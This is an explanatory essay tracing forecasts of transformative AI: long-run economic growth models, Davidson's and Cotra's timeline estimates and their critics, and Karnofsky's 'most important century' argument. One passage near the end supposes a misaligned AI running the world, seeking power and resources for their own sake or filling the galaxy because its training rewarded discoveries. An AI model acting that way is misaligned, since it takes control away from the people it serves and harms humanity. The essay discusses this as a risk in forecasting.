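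Roodman took the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it leaves out something that matters when growth is very fast. One possible omission is the time inventions take to spread, which would keep output finite, though still enormous. Another is the natural resources that the economy uses up. When he added these to the model, the simulated explosion in output turned into a crash. He concluded that the economy is less stable than it looks and could spike or plunge, and he thought AI was the most likely cause of another spike.

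### One curve or a few jumps

Economic growth may instead have sped up in a few separate jumps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fits three periods of steady exponential growth to two million years of world output.

| Mode | Time to double | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
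| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If another jump of similar size followed, the economy would double every one to three weeks. A doubling time of two weeks would multiply output by about 67 million in a year.

Hanson's estimates of when the next growth mode will begin are much weaker than his arithmetic. On one assumption about what the modes have in common, it would begin in 2067, 2075 or 2120. On another, two of the three dates had already passed when he wrote. When he fitted his preferred model to data up to 1900, it predicted a 22-fold increase in output over the 20th century, but the actual increase was 37-fold. The economy has also not moved towards the 6.3-year doubling time in the table. Hanson put the doubling time in 2000 at roughly 15 years, and by Roodman's figures the next doubling took 19. In the abstract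 of a later version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, which is about as strong a claim as two jumps between modes can support.

Hanson and Roodman both needed figures for ancient output, which nobody measured at the time. Researchers estimate it by guessing how many people were alive and multiplying by a subsistence income. Modern guesses about the ancient world also underlie the claim in Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a popular account of accelerating growth, that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have predicted infinite output around the early 21st century. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

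The different datasets can't be used to check one another because they share sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out that Angus Maddison, whose series many economists use, drew heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for the years before 1500. Kremer used the same atlas, and Hanson's figures come partly from it too. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane found that McEvedy and Jones gave 35% of countries an identical growth rate between the years 1 and 1000. They also defended their world total for AD 1 by arguing that it fitted a smoothly rising curve. A smooth curve in the data may therefore only reflect what they assumed.

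Garfinkel thinks a single change around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as ten thousand years of acceleration. When he fitted the growth equation to population before 1700, he got a value for B between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so steady exponential growth could have produced the same figures.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that if population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same growth rate would have multiplied it 13,000 times over the previous 10,000 years. Kremer's table shows only a 42-fold rise, from 4 million to 170 million, so growth must have sped up at some point. But Christiano accepted that the ancient data can hardly show whether it sped up before 1500. If population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same reasoning gives a hundredfold rise in the earlier period, and errors in the ancient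 figures could easily explain the gap between that and 42.

Christiano still prefers the continuous curve, because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the records are better, and because a model with three separate modes requires more adjustable numbers to fit the same history. Garfinkel replied that the rise after 1500 could be one slow transition, helped by potatoes and maize from the Americas. He added that foraging, farming and industrial economies work so differently that a jump between them would not be surprising. He called the two readings at least comparably plausible, but did not claim to have refuted the curve.

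In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1. His own estimate of B for output since 10,000 BC was about 0.55, and any value above zero is enough for output to reach infinity. He is right, and most of Garfinkel's range lies above zero. But this shows only that the old data don't rule out acceleration, not that they are evidence for it. Roodman also found separate jumps quite plausible and gave significant weight to the idea that they have all already happened.

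The large rise in growth around the industrial revolution is well established, but the earlier pattern is less certain. If growth has followed a single curve, a further acceleration is overdue. If it has risen in jumps, another jump is possible, but two or three examples are too few to predict when. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky accepts that the second reading would somewhat weaken his argument. He then relies on Hanson's projection instead, which is much weaker than he needs if the date matters.

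### Steady growth, and what AI would change

Growth in the richest countries has not accelerated in this way for generations. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and is very close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023). Electricity, the internal combustion engine and semiconductors all spread during that time, but growth did not speed up.

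This steadiness makes Roodman's date later. With B at 0.55, an economy that reaches infinity in 2047 should already have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. The doubling between 2000 and 2019 implies growth of about 3.7% a year, and using that rate in the equation moves the date to about 2069. A few more decades of ordinary growth would keep making it later.

The fall in birth rates can explain why growth stopped accelerating, but not why it held at 2% while new ideas became harder to find. Jones reports that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it had in the 1970s. He explains the steady growth by pointing out that rich countries kept adding researchers. He divides the 2% growth since the 1950s as follows.

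| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More research effort relative to the size of the economy | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better use of people and resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 |

Only population growth could continue indefinitely, since countries cannot keep raising the share of people who do research or the number of years they spend in school. Jones suggests that the lasting part of growth may be about 0.3% a year. Even that may be too high, because women in high-income countries now have 1.7 children on average, too few to keep the population level. If the number of people looking for ideas shrinks, growth eventually stops. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, had already suggested that AI could prevent this by replacing people as researchers.

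Davidson's long report, written for Open Philanthropy at Karnofsky's prompting, tries to work out how such AI would affect growth. He agrees with Karnofsky that AI researchers could restore the loop. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a human researcher, and parents decide how many children to have for their own reasons. But once a developer has an AI system that can do the same job, anyone who can pay for the computers can run another copy.

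Growth would then accelerate, as a simple case shows. Suppose machines can do every job, so that output is Y = A × K, where K is the number of machines and A is the output per machine. If the world spends a fixed share s of its output on new machines, their number grows at the rate s × A. Better technology raises A, which raises the growth rate. Today's economy does not behave like this because machines need people to work with them, so adding machines without adding workers raises output by less and less.

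In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Each generation, it adds an amount equal to its output to each of the four inputs. Output goes from 1 to 4 to 36, and would reach 1,764 in the next generation. If technology never improved, output would go from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

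Steady growth since 1880 is therefore weak evidence against an explosion caused by AI. Davidson argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the models that best explain the steady period also predict acceleration if output once again produces more people, or something that does their work. He assigns about 75% probability to models of this type. He also found that theories in which growth stays constant forever usually need one quantity to have an exact value. If it is slightly higher, growth keeps accelerating, and if it is slightly lower, growth falls towards zero. The steady growth of the last 150 years therefore looks more like a temporary phase than a stable long-run state.

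Economists mostly expect the phase to continue. In the survey Davidson relies on, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the organisers showed them only 20th-century figures and did not ask about AI or explosive growth, so the survey reflects economists' default assumptions more than what they would say about this argument. Davidson thought explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was also highly plausible. The prediction of explosive growth depends on machines doing nearly everything, because any important task that still needed people could become a bottleneck.

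### How long 2% a year could last

Whatever happened in the past, the present rate of economic growth cannot continue indefinitely. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky adapted a calculation from Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, to show how long it could last.

1. An economy that grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years becomes 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10^70, times as large.
2. A high estimate of the Milky Way's mass is 4.5 × 10^12 times that of the sun. If all of it were hydrogen, the lightest atom, the galaxy would contain about 5.4 × 10^69 atoms.
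3. People would therefore have to get about six of today's entire world economies out of every atom in the galaxy.

No other large galaxy is close enough to reach in 8,200 years, even at the speed of light. Even if the economy could expand instantly into the four billion galaxies within range of Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes, that would delay the limit by only about 1,100 years. Slower growth would delay it for longer. At the 0.3% a year that Jones thinks may be sustainable, the economy would take about 54,000 years to reach the size it would otherwise reach in 8,200.

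Energy would run out sooner, according to an estimate Karnofsky cites. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the sun's whole output within 1,400 years and the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500.

Many readers objected that value can grow without using more matter. A good song takes no more atoms than a bad one, and people might keep finding better uses for the same materials. Karnofsky replied in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* by granting absurdly generous assumptions. Suppose the best single second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. A year of such seconds would be worth about 3 × 10^8 times the world economy. Suppose also that every atom in the galaxy could be a person having a year like that. Growth of 2% a year would reach even this level in about 9,150 years, less than a thousand years later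 than before. If growth continued at that rate for another 1,200 years, each of those people's years would have to be 20 billion times better still.

Karnofsky admits that this doesn't prove anything is impossible. He is talking about real growth, in which the world has 2% more each year of whatever makes output valuable. Statisticians compare one year's prices with the next, and by some convention they might keep reporting 2% growth long after it had stopped meaning anything like that. But for growth in the sense that matters to people, the reply does little to extend how long the trend could last. It would have to hold for thousands of years, and the trend it is meant to defend is only a couple of centuries old.

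Growth at today's pace must therefore end eventually, and Karnofsky sees three ways it could. In stagnation, growth fades as people run out of discoveries or resources. In an explosion, it speeds up until it hits the limits. In a collapse, a catastrophe destroys much of the economy or kills everyone. An explosion would be brief, and stagnation or collapse would have to follow, because an economy that doubled every year would pass the one-atom limit within 250 years, and one that doubled every month would pass it within 20.

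None of this shows that 2% growth will end this century. If it were equally likely to end in any of the 82 centuries in the next 8,200 years, the chance of it ending in this one would be about 1.2%. Jones's figures on education and birth rates are a reason to expect a slowdown much sooner than 8,200 years from now. A reason to expect a growth explosion soon has to come from AI, and it depends on when machines will be able to do the work of researchers.

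## 2020 and 2021: the first systematic estimates of when such AI would arrive

Two researchers at Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, estimated when AI might be able to do researchers' jobs. Davidson based his estimate on how long people had been trying to build it, and Cotra based hers on how much computation it might need and when somebody could pay for it. AI has since advanced faster than either expected, so their dates are mainly of historical interest. Their methods still matter because Karnofsky relied on them in 2021 and later forecasters corrected them instead of starting again.

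### Estimating from a record of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability they should give to AGI by 2036.

The simplest answer uses a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He devised it to work out how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. The rule also works for something that has never happened.

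1. Suppose AGI has the same chance p of arriving in any year, and nobody knows what p is. Laplace's rule begins by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
2. For a given p, the chance of n failed years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1).
3. By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m failed years in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that m more years fail once n have failed, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

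By 2021, researchers had tried to build AGI for 65 years without success, and 15 years remained until 2036. The chance of AGI by then is therefore 1 − 66/81, or about 19%. Davidson counts 64 years of failure and 16 years remaining, which gives 20%.

He thinks this is much too high. Before any research has taken place, the rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and people knew this in 1956. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a smaller first-year chance, 1/N. After n failed years, the chance of success within the next m is then

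m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. If N is 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

A low first-year chance also makes the failures less informative. Under Laplace's rule, 64 years of failure cut the yearly chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66, but if the chance starts at 1 in 300, they cut it only to 1 in 364. People who put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1% must therefore think that AGI looked likely to take many centuries even before anyone had tried, because decades of failure cannot be the main justification for so low a figure.

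Davidson chose 1 in 300 by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to achieve. He lists 11 major scientific and technological advances, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out efforts that failed, so he gives a field like AI only a 25% chance of reaching its goal in the first century, which works out at about 1 in 300 for the first year. Each year, mathematicians solve about one in 170 of the notable conjectures still open. Davidson calls all these comparisons fairly weak and accepts anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, so his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 ranges from 1.5% to 9%.

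These estimates count a year with a handful of researchers the same as a year with thousands, so Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI as one attempt. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, whereas American research in general had grown by 4.3% a year. One year of AI research therefore contained about as many attempts as two and a half years in a typical field. On this count, the 64 failed years are equivalent to about 159 years and the next 16 to about 40, which gives a probability of 40/498, or 8%. The extra failures lower the probability, but when the first-year chance is small, the extra future attempts raise it by more.

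Davidson's estimate of the probability rises further when he takes growth in computation into account. The price of computation fell about a hundred-billion-fold between 1956 and 2020, and he expected it to fall another hundredfold by 2036. OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on computation to train its language model GPT-3, and Davidson thought the largest training run of 2036 might cost from $100 million to $100 billion.

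| What counts as an attempt | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson gave the three versions equal weight at the start and set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then gave less weight to the versions under which it was most surprising that AGI had not yet been developed. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35%. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* adds the figure for 2060: 13%, with a range of 3 to 25%. He notes that transformative AI could be more likely than this, since a system like PASTA might arrive without full AGI.

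One reader, commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, called the method useless, arguing that AI research has no clear "first trial" that could be given a sensible probability. Davidson had tested a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. This version made success much less likely in the early decades, but after about fifty years its yearly probability of success was within a factor of two of the simple version's.

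That agreement depends on having no idea how many steps remain, but by 2021 people knew something about what AI could and could not do. Davidson left such evidence out on purpose, and he admitted that this made his figures for the next few years too high. For anyone sure that AGI would not arrive by 2025, his estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. The calculation is best used as a prior, and that prior is high enough that moderately good evidence about AI could make AGI this century likely.

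### Estimating from the human brain

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) uses much more of that evidence. She asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train a transformative AI with methods like those of 2020. In training, a neural network makes a huge number of attempts at a task, and after each one the software adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody knew how much training would be enough, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide, because it can do the work in question.

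Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague, had estimated the brain's computing power, partly by counting the signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If imitating the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, a computer would need 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second to match the brain. Davidson gives Carlsmith's median as 10^15. The true figure could be much higher if single neurons do more than pass on signals, which was also Vinge's worry about his own dates.

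It is less clear what should count as training a brain. Cotra used six answers, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) gives her median estimate for each anchor and the weight she put on it.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a child growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network practises tasks lasting up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
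| Genome | The network has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The tasks last from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The tasks last from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of every nervous system since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, and even the lifetime anchor requires about 30,000 times as much.

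A human brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Cotra's lifetime figure is 10,000 times higher, partly because engineers' first designs are usually less efficient than nature's. A lower figure would also imply that some AI systems trained by 2020 had a good chance of being transformative, and they plainly were not. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm.

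Cotra gave most of the weight to the three horizon anchors. In these, she assumed that the network needs about as much computing power as a brain (she allowed ten times as much, in case the network was less efficient) and that larger networks need more practice. The total computation for training then depends on how long each attempt takes before anyone can tell whether a change to the network has helped. A million attempts at naming an animal in a photograph take little computation, but a million attempts at a year-long research project would take a prohibitive amount.

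However, an AI may not need to make long attempts at a task to learn to do long tasks. Karnofsky's account of biological anchors in *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of an AI that learns only to add a good next sentence to an unfinished essay, and can then write a whole essay by repeating this. Cotra's estimates differ by a factor of about 100,000 depending on whether research can be divided up in the same way, which she named as her largest source of uncertainty.

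Training a brain-sized network on the longest tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than the world's total wealth. Cotra projected three trends that would make such training affordable.

- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years.
- The price of computation would halve every two and a half years or so, until it was a million times lower.
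- After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

She then estimated, for each year, the chance that the largest affordable training run would be big enough. This gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

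### Objections to biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected forecasts based on biological computation in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He began with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 compared computers with brains and forecast strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky's main argument was that AI researchers will not produce intelligence the way evolution or a growing child does, so the computation biology used is almost no guide to how much they will need. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900, but many people could by 1920, mainly because they had learned how. Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's dates were too late. If existing methods would not produce transformative AI until the 2050s, he argued, researchers would probably find better ones first.

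Shortly before Yudkowsky's essay, Karnofsky defended Cotra's method against sceptics in general in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). He argued that if a crude and wasteful method would work by a certain date, better methods can only bring the date forward, so Cotra's estimate is useful as a rough upper limit. This is a good answer to the complaint that future AI will not be trained in the way she assumed, but the limit holds only if the crude method would work at all. Besides paying for computers, developers would have to find a way for a network to make an enormous number of attempts at research and have each one judged. And if evolution were the only reliable anchor, Cotra's figure would be too low, since it counts the animals' nervous systems but not their environment.

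Other critics said that systems like GPT-3 only recognise patterns, and that no amount of training would give them real understanding. Karnofsky doubted that recognising patterns and understanding are deeply different, and thought that people who made this argument had a poor record of predicting which tasks would be difficult for AI. He added that Cotra's dates would be too early only if transformative AI needed breakthroughs that well-funded researchers could not make in several decades.

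*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a review from April 2020, also criticises how she combined the anchors. She took a weighted average, which makes sense if one anchor is right and nobody knows which. If each is instead a rough measurement of the same quantity, they should be combined into an estimate with a narrower range than any of them. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model mostly restated its assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper, because people could then eventually afford the computation any anchor required.

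*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that Nostalgebraist was right to suspect that one or two weakly supported numbers controlled the result, though the important one was how fast algorithms improve. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers cannot work directly on a goal that nobody has yet reached. Better algorithms actually made training the most advanced AI about three times as efficient each year, compared with the yearly gain of about 30% she had assumed.

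Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. The dispute over anchors hardly mattered, because Cotra's dates would barely have changed if she had used only a brain-sized network practising tasks of hours to days. Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late, but no new method had overtaken deep learning by early 2026.

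In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. One reason was that she now set a lower bar for transformative AI. She thought AI that could take over AI research might be enough, because it could then help to develop everything else.

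### Asking AI researchers

Surveys offered a poor check on these calculations. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey before 2022, questioning researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. On average, the 352 who replied gave a 50% chance that by 2061 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 10% chance that this would happen by 2025. A survey in late 2019 gave a similar date for a 50% chance, 2060.

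Grace and her colleagues asked some of the researchers about occupations instead of tasks. These researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation within 122 years, by 2138. Machines that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation, so this date should be no later than the one for tasks, but it was 77 years later. Researchers also gave later dates when asked for the probability of such machines by a given year than when asked for the year by which they would reach a given probability. Researchers from Asia expected machines that could do every task better than people in 30 years, and those from North America expected them in 74.

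Who is surveyed also affects the answer. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had found a median estimate of 2040 in 2012 and 2013, but some of their respondents had attended conferences on AGI and presumably took it more seriously than most.

Differences this large suggest that many researchers had no settled view. People who know how to build today's systems are not necessarily good at forecasting those of 2060. Karnofsky claimed only that the best survey was broadly consistent with his own forecast. The surveys are better evidence that people building AI, and not only outsiders, took such AI seriously than of when it would arrive, since many of those people thought it could arrive within their children's lifetimes.

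### The history of AI hype

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. People who remember forecasts like this, or those of Good and Moravec, often argue that excited technologists always think human-level AI is close and are always wrong.

Muehlhauser examined this history for Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky quotes his conclusions. Enthusiasm peaked between 1956 and 1973, although later writers have often exaggerated how extreme the best-known predictions were. After about 1973, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a possibility for the next few decades, partly because the earlier optimism had failed. Another boom in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that businesses hoped would apply specialist knowledge to narrow problems. A 1972 survey fits this account. Donald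 Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence, and most chose 20 years, 50 years or more than 50.

So the record contains one main period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, which is some evidence, though much weaker than an unbroken series of false alarms would be. The people who were wrong in the 1960s included leaders of the field, and Muehlhauser was not sure he would have seen through their claims at the time, though he guessed that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus would have persuaded him. Their mistake is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but a weaker reason to think human-level AI must be far away. Davidson's calculation already includes every year in which nobody built it, so treating the failed predictions as a further reason to expect delay would partly count those years twice.

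### Forecasts without a design

None of these estimates required a detailed account of how transformative AI would work. Davidson needed only a record of how much effort researchers had put into building it without success. Cotra assumed that developers would train a very large network by trial and error, but she did not say what its parts would be or how it would learn to plan an experiment. The researchers who answered surveys did not have to explain their dates. Forecasters could therefore estimate when a machine would arrive before anyone knew how to build it, but if AI lacked some essential ability, such as learning from a few examples, their forecasts could not show how long developers would take to add it.

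The estimates were also not fully independent of one another. Davidson took his projections of computing prices and spending from Cotra's draft, and both used Carlsmith's estimate of the brain. All three worked for Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then helped to run, as he pointed out when he cited them. Agreement between their results is therefore weaker support than agreement between separate groups with separate data would be. The largest disagreement was between Davidson, who gave AGI a 20% chance by 2100, and Cotra, who gave transformative AI 78%. Some of that gap reflects the stricter definition of AGI, but most of it depends on whether the methods of 2020 would be sufficient to build such AI, given enough computation.

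## 2021: the full argument for a most important century

Cotra and Davidson tried to estimate when transformative AI might arrive, but not what would happen afterwards. In 2021 Karnofsky combined their forecasts with the older work on growth and space settlement in a series of eleven posts on Cold Takes. The posts begin with the future of the galaxy and reach AI about halfway through, which isn't the order of the argument. In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he said his central claim is that transformative AI could arrive this century, and that the material on how strange our time is is there only to answer people who find that claim too strange to believe.

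In logical order, the argument has five premises.

1. Developers will probably build something like PASTA by 2100.
2. PASTA would speed up science and technology enormously, because anyone with more computers could run more researchers.
3. The resulting technology would soon bring about a world in which humans as we know them are no longer the main force in events.
4. Whatever took their place could build a stable civilisation that fills the galaxy for billions of years.
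5. People alive before and during the change can affect how it turns out.

The argument needs the fourth premise to support the stronger meaning of "most important century", in which this century shapes the galaxy's whole future. The other premises support only the weaker meaning, in which this century is humans' last chance to shape what comes after them.

Karnofsky gave probabilities for the arrival of AI, the displacement of humans and the galactic civilisation, but none for the premise that people can affect the outcome. On Cold Takes he calls this a big "if", since it depends on people understanding the situation well enough to find actions that help. He also had to explain why earlier centuries don't have an equal claim to being the most important, since everything people did then affected the future too. In the collected Cold Takes series, he answers that those effects were far more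 chaotic and unpredictable than the effects of actions taken close to the change.

### The Duplicator

The second premise rests on a thought experiment in *The Duplicator*, where Karnofsky borrows a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies anyone who walks into it. Each copy has the original's memories and skills from the start, unlike a clone, which would begin life as a baby. People can make as many copies as they can pay for, including copies of themselves as they were at an earlier date.

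The Duplicator would make more of some people's scarce time available by copying them. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could run all the experiments she has no time for, or retrain as physicists and computer scientists. Copies of the American president could meet every voter who wanted an interview. The effect on growth would be much larger, because people who no longer use extra wealth to have more children could use it to add adults to the population.

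Karnofsky illustrates this with a small economy of 100 people who each produce one unit a year. Every ten units of output pay for one new copy, and the 100 people have enough ideas in a year to raise productivity by 5%. If the supply of ideas grows in step with the population, the economy develops like this:

| Year | People | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
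| 5 | 151 | 1.3 | 189 |
| 10 | 302 | 2.0 | 607 |
| 15 | 1,085 | 5.9 | 6,430 |
| 18 | 8,940 | 45 | 404,000 |
| 20 | 1.3 million | 6,350 | 8 billion |

Very little seems to happen for the first ten years. By the end, output grows more than 600-fold in a single year. Karnofsky also tried a version in which the population grows at a steady exponential rate, and his spreadsheet simulated about a thousand years without reaching numbers too large for it to handle.

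Two assumptions in the table favour fast growth: each new idea is as easy to find as the last, and the economy never runs short of land, metal or energy. Karnofsky accepts that ideas get harder to find, so the number of people must rise faster than the difficulty does. He also expects a real economy to hit physical limits, perhaps after a period in which it doubles every year or even every month. Such growth might end scarcity, or people might race to copy themselves in order to take over the population.

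One reader objected that the large number of copies might never exist, because a few improved minds could do the same work more cheaply. Growth could still explode in that case, but because of better minds rather than more of them.

### Digital people

Nobody knows how to build a Duplicator, but software is easy to copy. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a computer simulation of a particular person, living in a virtual world and reacting to virtual hunger or bad weather just as the original would. Engineers might create one by simulating a human brain in detail, which is known as mind uploading. He draws much of this picture from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, though he finds the book too specific in places.

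Digital people could run faster than biological ones, perhaps by a factor of thousands or millions. At a thousand times normal speed, someone could do a year's thinking in under nine hours. A scientist stuck on a problem could make hundreds of copies, have each try a different approach, and then copy the one who succeeded. The others could retire to a pleasant virtual life at a very slow speed, which would take little computing power.

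Karnofsky thinks this would also change what people know about themselves. To learn whether meditation helps, researchers must now recruit many volunteers and hope the differences between them average out. A digital person could have a copy meditate for several years at high speed before deciding whether to take it up. People could also test how prejudiced they are by presenting the same argument to several copies of themselves and varying the speaker's apparent race or sex.

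Whoever controls a virtual world controls everything its inhabitants experience. Programmers could rid it of disease and hunger, and make violence impossible by never transmitting the sensation of a blow. But if the law let people run anything on their own computers, an owner could force copies of people to work, experiment on them without consent, or publish them for strangers to abuse. A ruler could also have the software return a society to an earlier state whenever it began to change, which is one way lock-in might happen. Karnofsky thinks the rules people set in the first years could irreversibly decide which of these worlds comes about, though he doesn't predict which.

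Digital people would also find it much easier to settle space. They would need only material to build computers and energy to run them, not air, farmland or an Earth-like planet.

Karnofsky assumes that digital people would be conscious. If they weren't, they could still do research and build spacecraft, so the economic part of the argument would hold, but nobody would live the wonderful or terrible lives he describes. Mind uploading may also prove impossible. Roodman pointed out to him that this would be a surprising discovery too, because it would mean that no computer could ever replicate what a brain does. The argument doesn't depend on uploading in particular, since any technology that could copy minds and closely control their surroundings would have similar effects.

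### From PASTA to a world that humans don't run

Digital people need technology far beyond that of 2021, and Karnofsky uses PASTA to explain how it could arrive soon. He describes how developers might train PASTA with existing methods. In the crudest version, an AI plays a "game" of advancing science. Its moves include downloading papers and designing experiments, and a panel of people scores them.

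He calls this wildly impractical and expects developers to train many systems for different jobs, including judging work. For example, they could train one AI to recognise original papers from how researchers later cited them, then use its ratings to train a second AI to recognise originality from the text alone. The second AI could judge new papers without waiting years for citations, and so give quick feedback to a third that was learning to write papers. Other systems might first learn how to learn from a textbook, then use one to learn chemistry, much as a student does. Companies would sell these systems separately, and at some point together they could do everything scientists do.

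Karnofsky thinks Good's intelligence explosion might happen, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Even if PASTA were only as good as people at finding cheaper ways to make more PASTA, the number of PASTA systems could still grow like the number of copies in the Duplicator economy.

Karnofsky considers three sorts of world that might follow. In the first, PASTA leads to digital people, and the earliest of them multiply and work too fast for biological humans to keep up. Who they are and what rules they live under could then matter for a very long time. In the second, misaligned AI runs the world. It might fill the galaxy with settlements devoted to science because its training rewarded discoveries, or it might seek power and resources for their own sake. Several such systems might also fight one another, some of them partly under human control. He calls the third "something else". In the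 weaker sense of "most important", the century would also qualify if civilisation ended, for example because people used PASTA to design devastating biological weapons.

Humans might instead stay in charge and use AI as a tool. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Karnofsky described success in roughly those terms. AI would do what people intended, no single person or government would control it, and the world would keep getting richer and wiser. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that this could last for thousands of years, and compared it to chimpanzees hoping that humans would be their tools. The comparison supports the third premise, but doesn't show whether humans would lose their place soon after PASTA arrived or much later.

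### How likely Karnofsky thought it was

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. If it arrived this century, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in events. If that happened, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation. The two meanings of "most important century" then have these probabilities:

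- weaker meaning: 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3
- stronger meaning: 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6

He summarises the two products as 15–30%, a little below both. This is odd because two of the factors are minimums, so the true products could be higher. But he never meant the figures to be precise. When Patel later asked how likely lock-in would be if transformative AI arrived, he suggested "a quarter, a third, a half" and admitted he was making up numbers.

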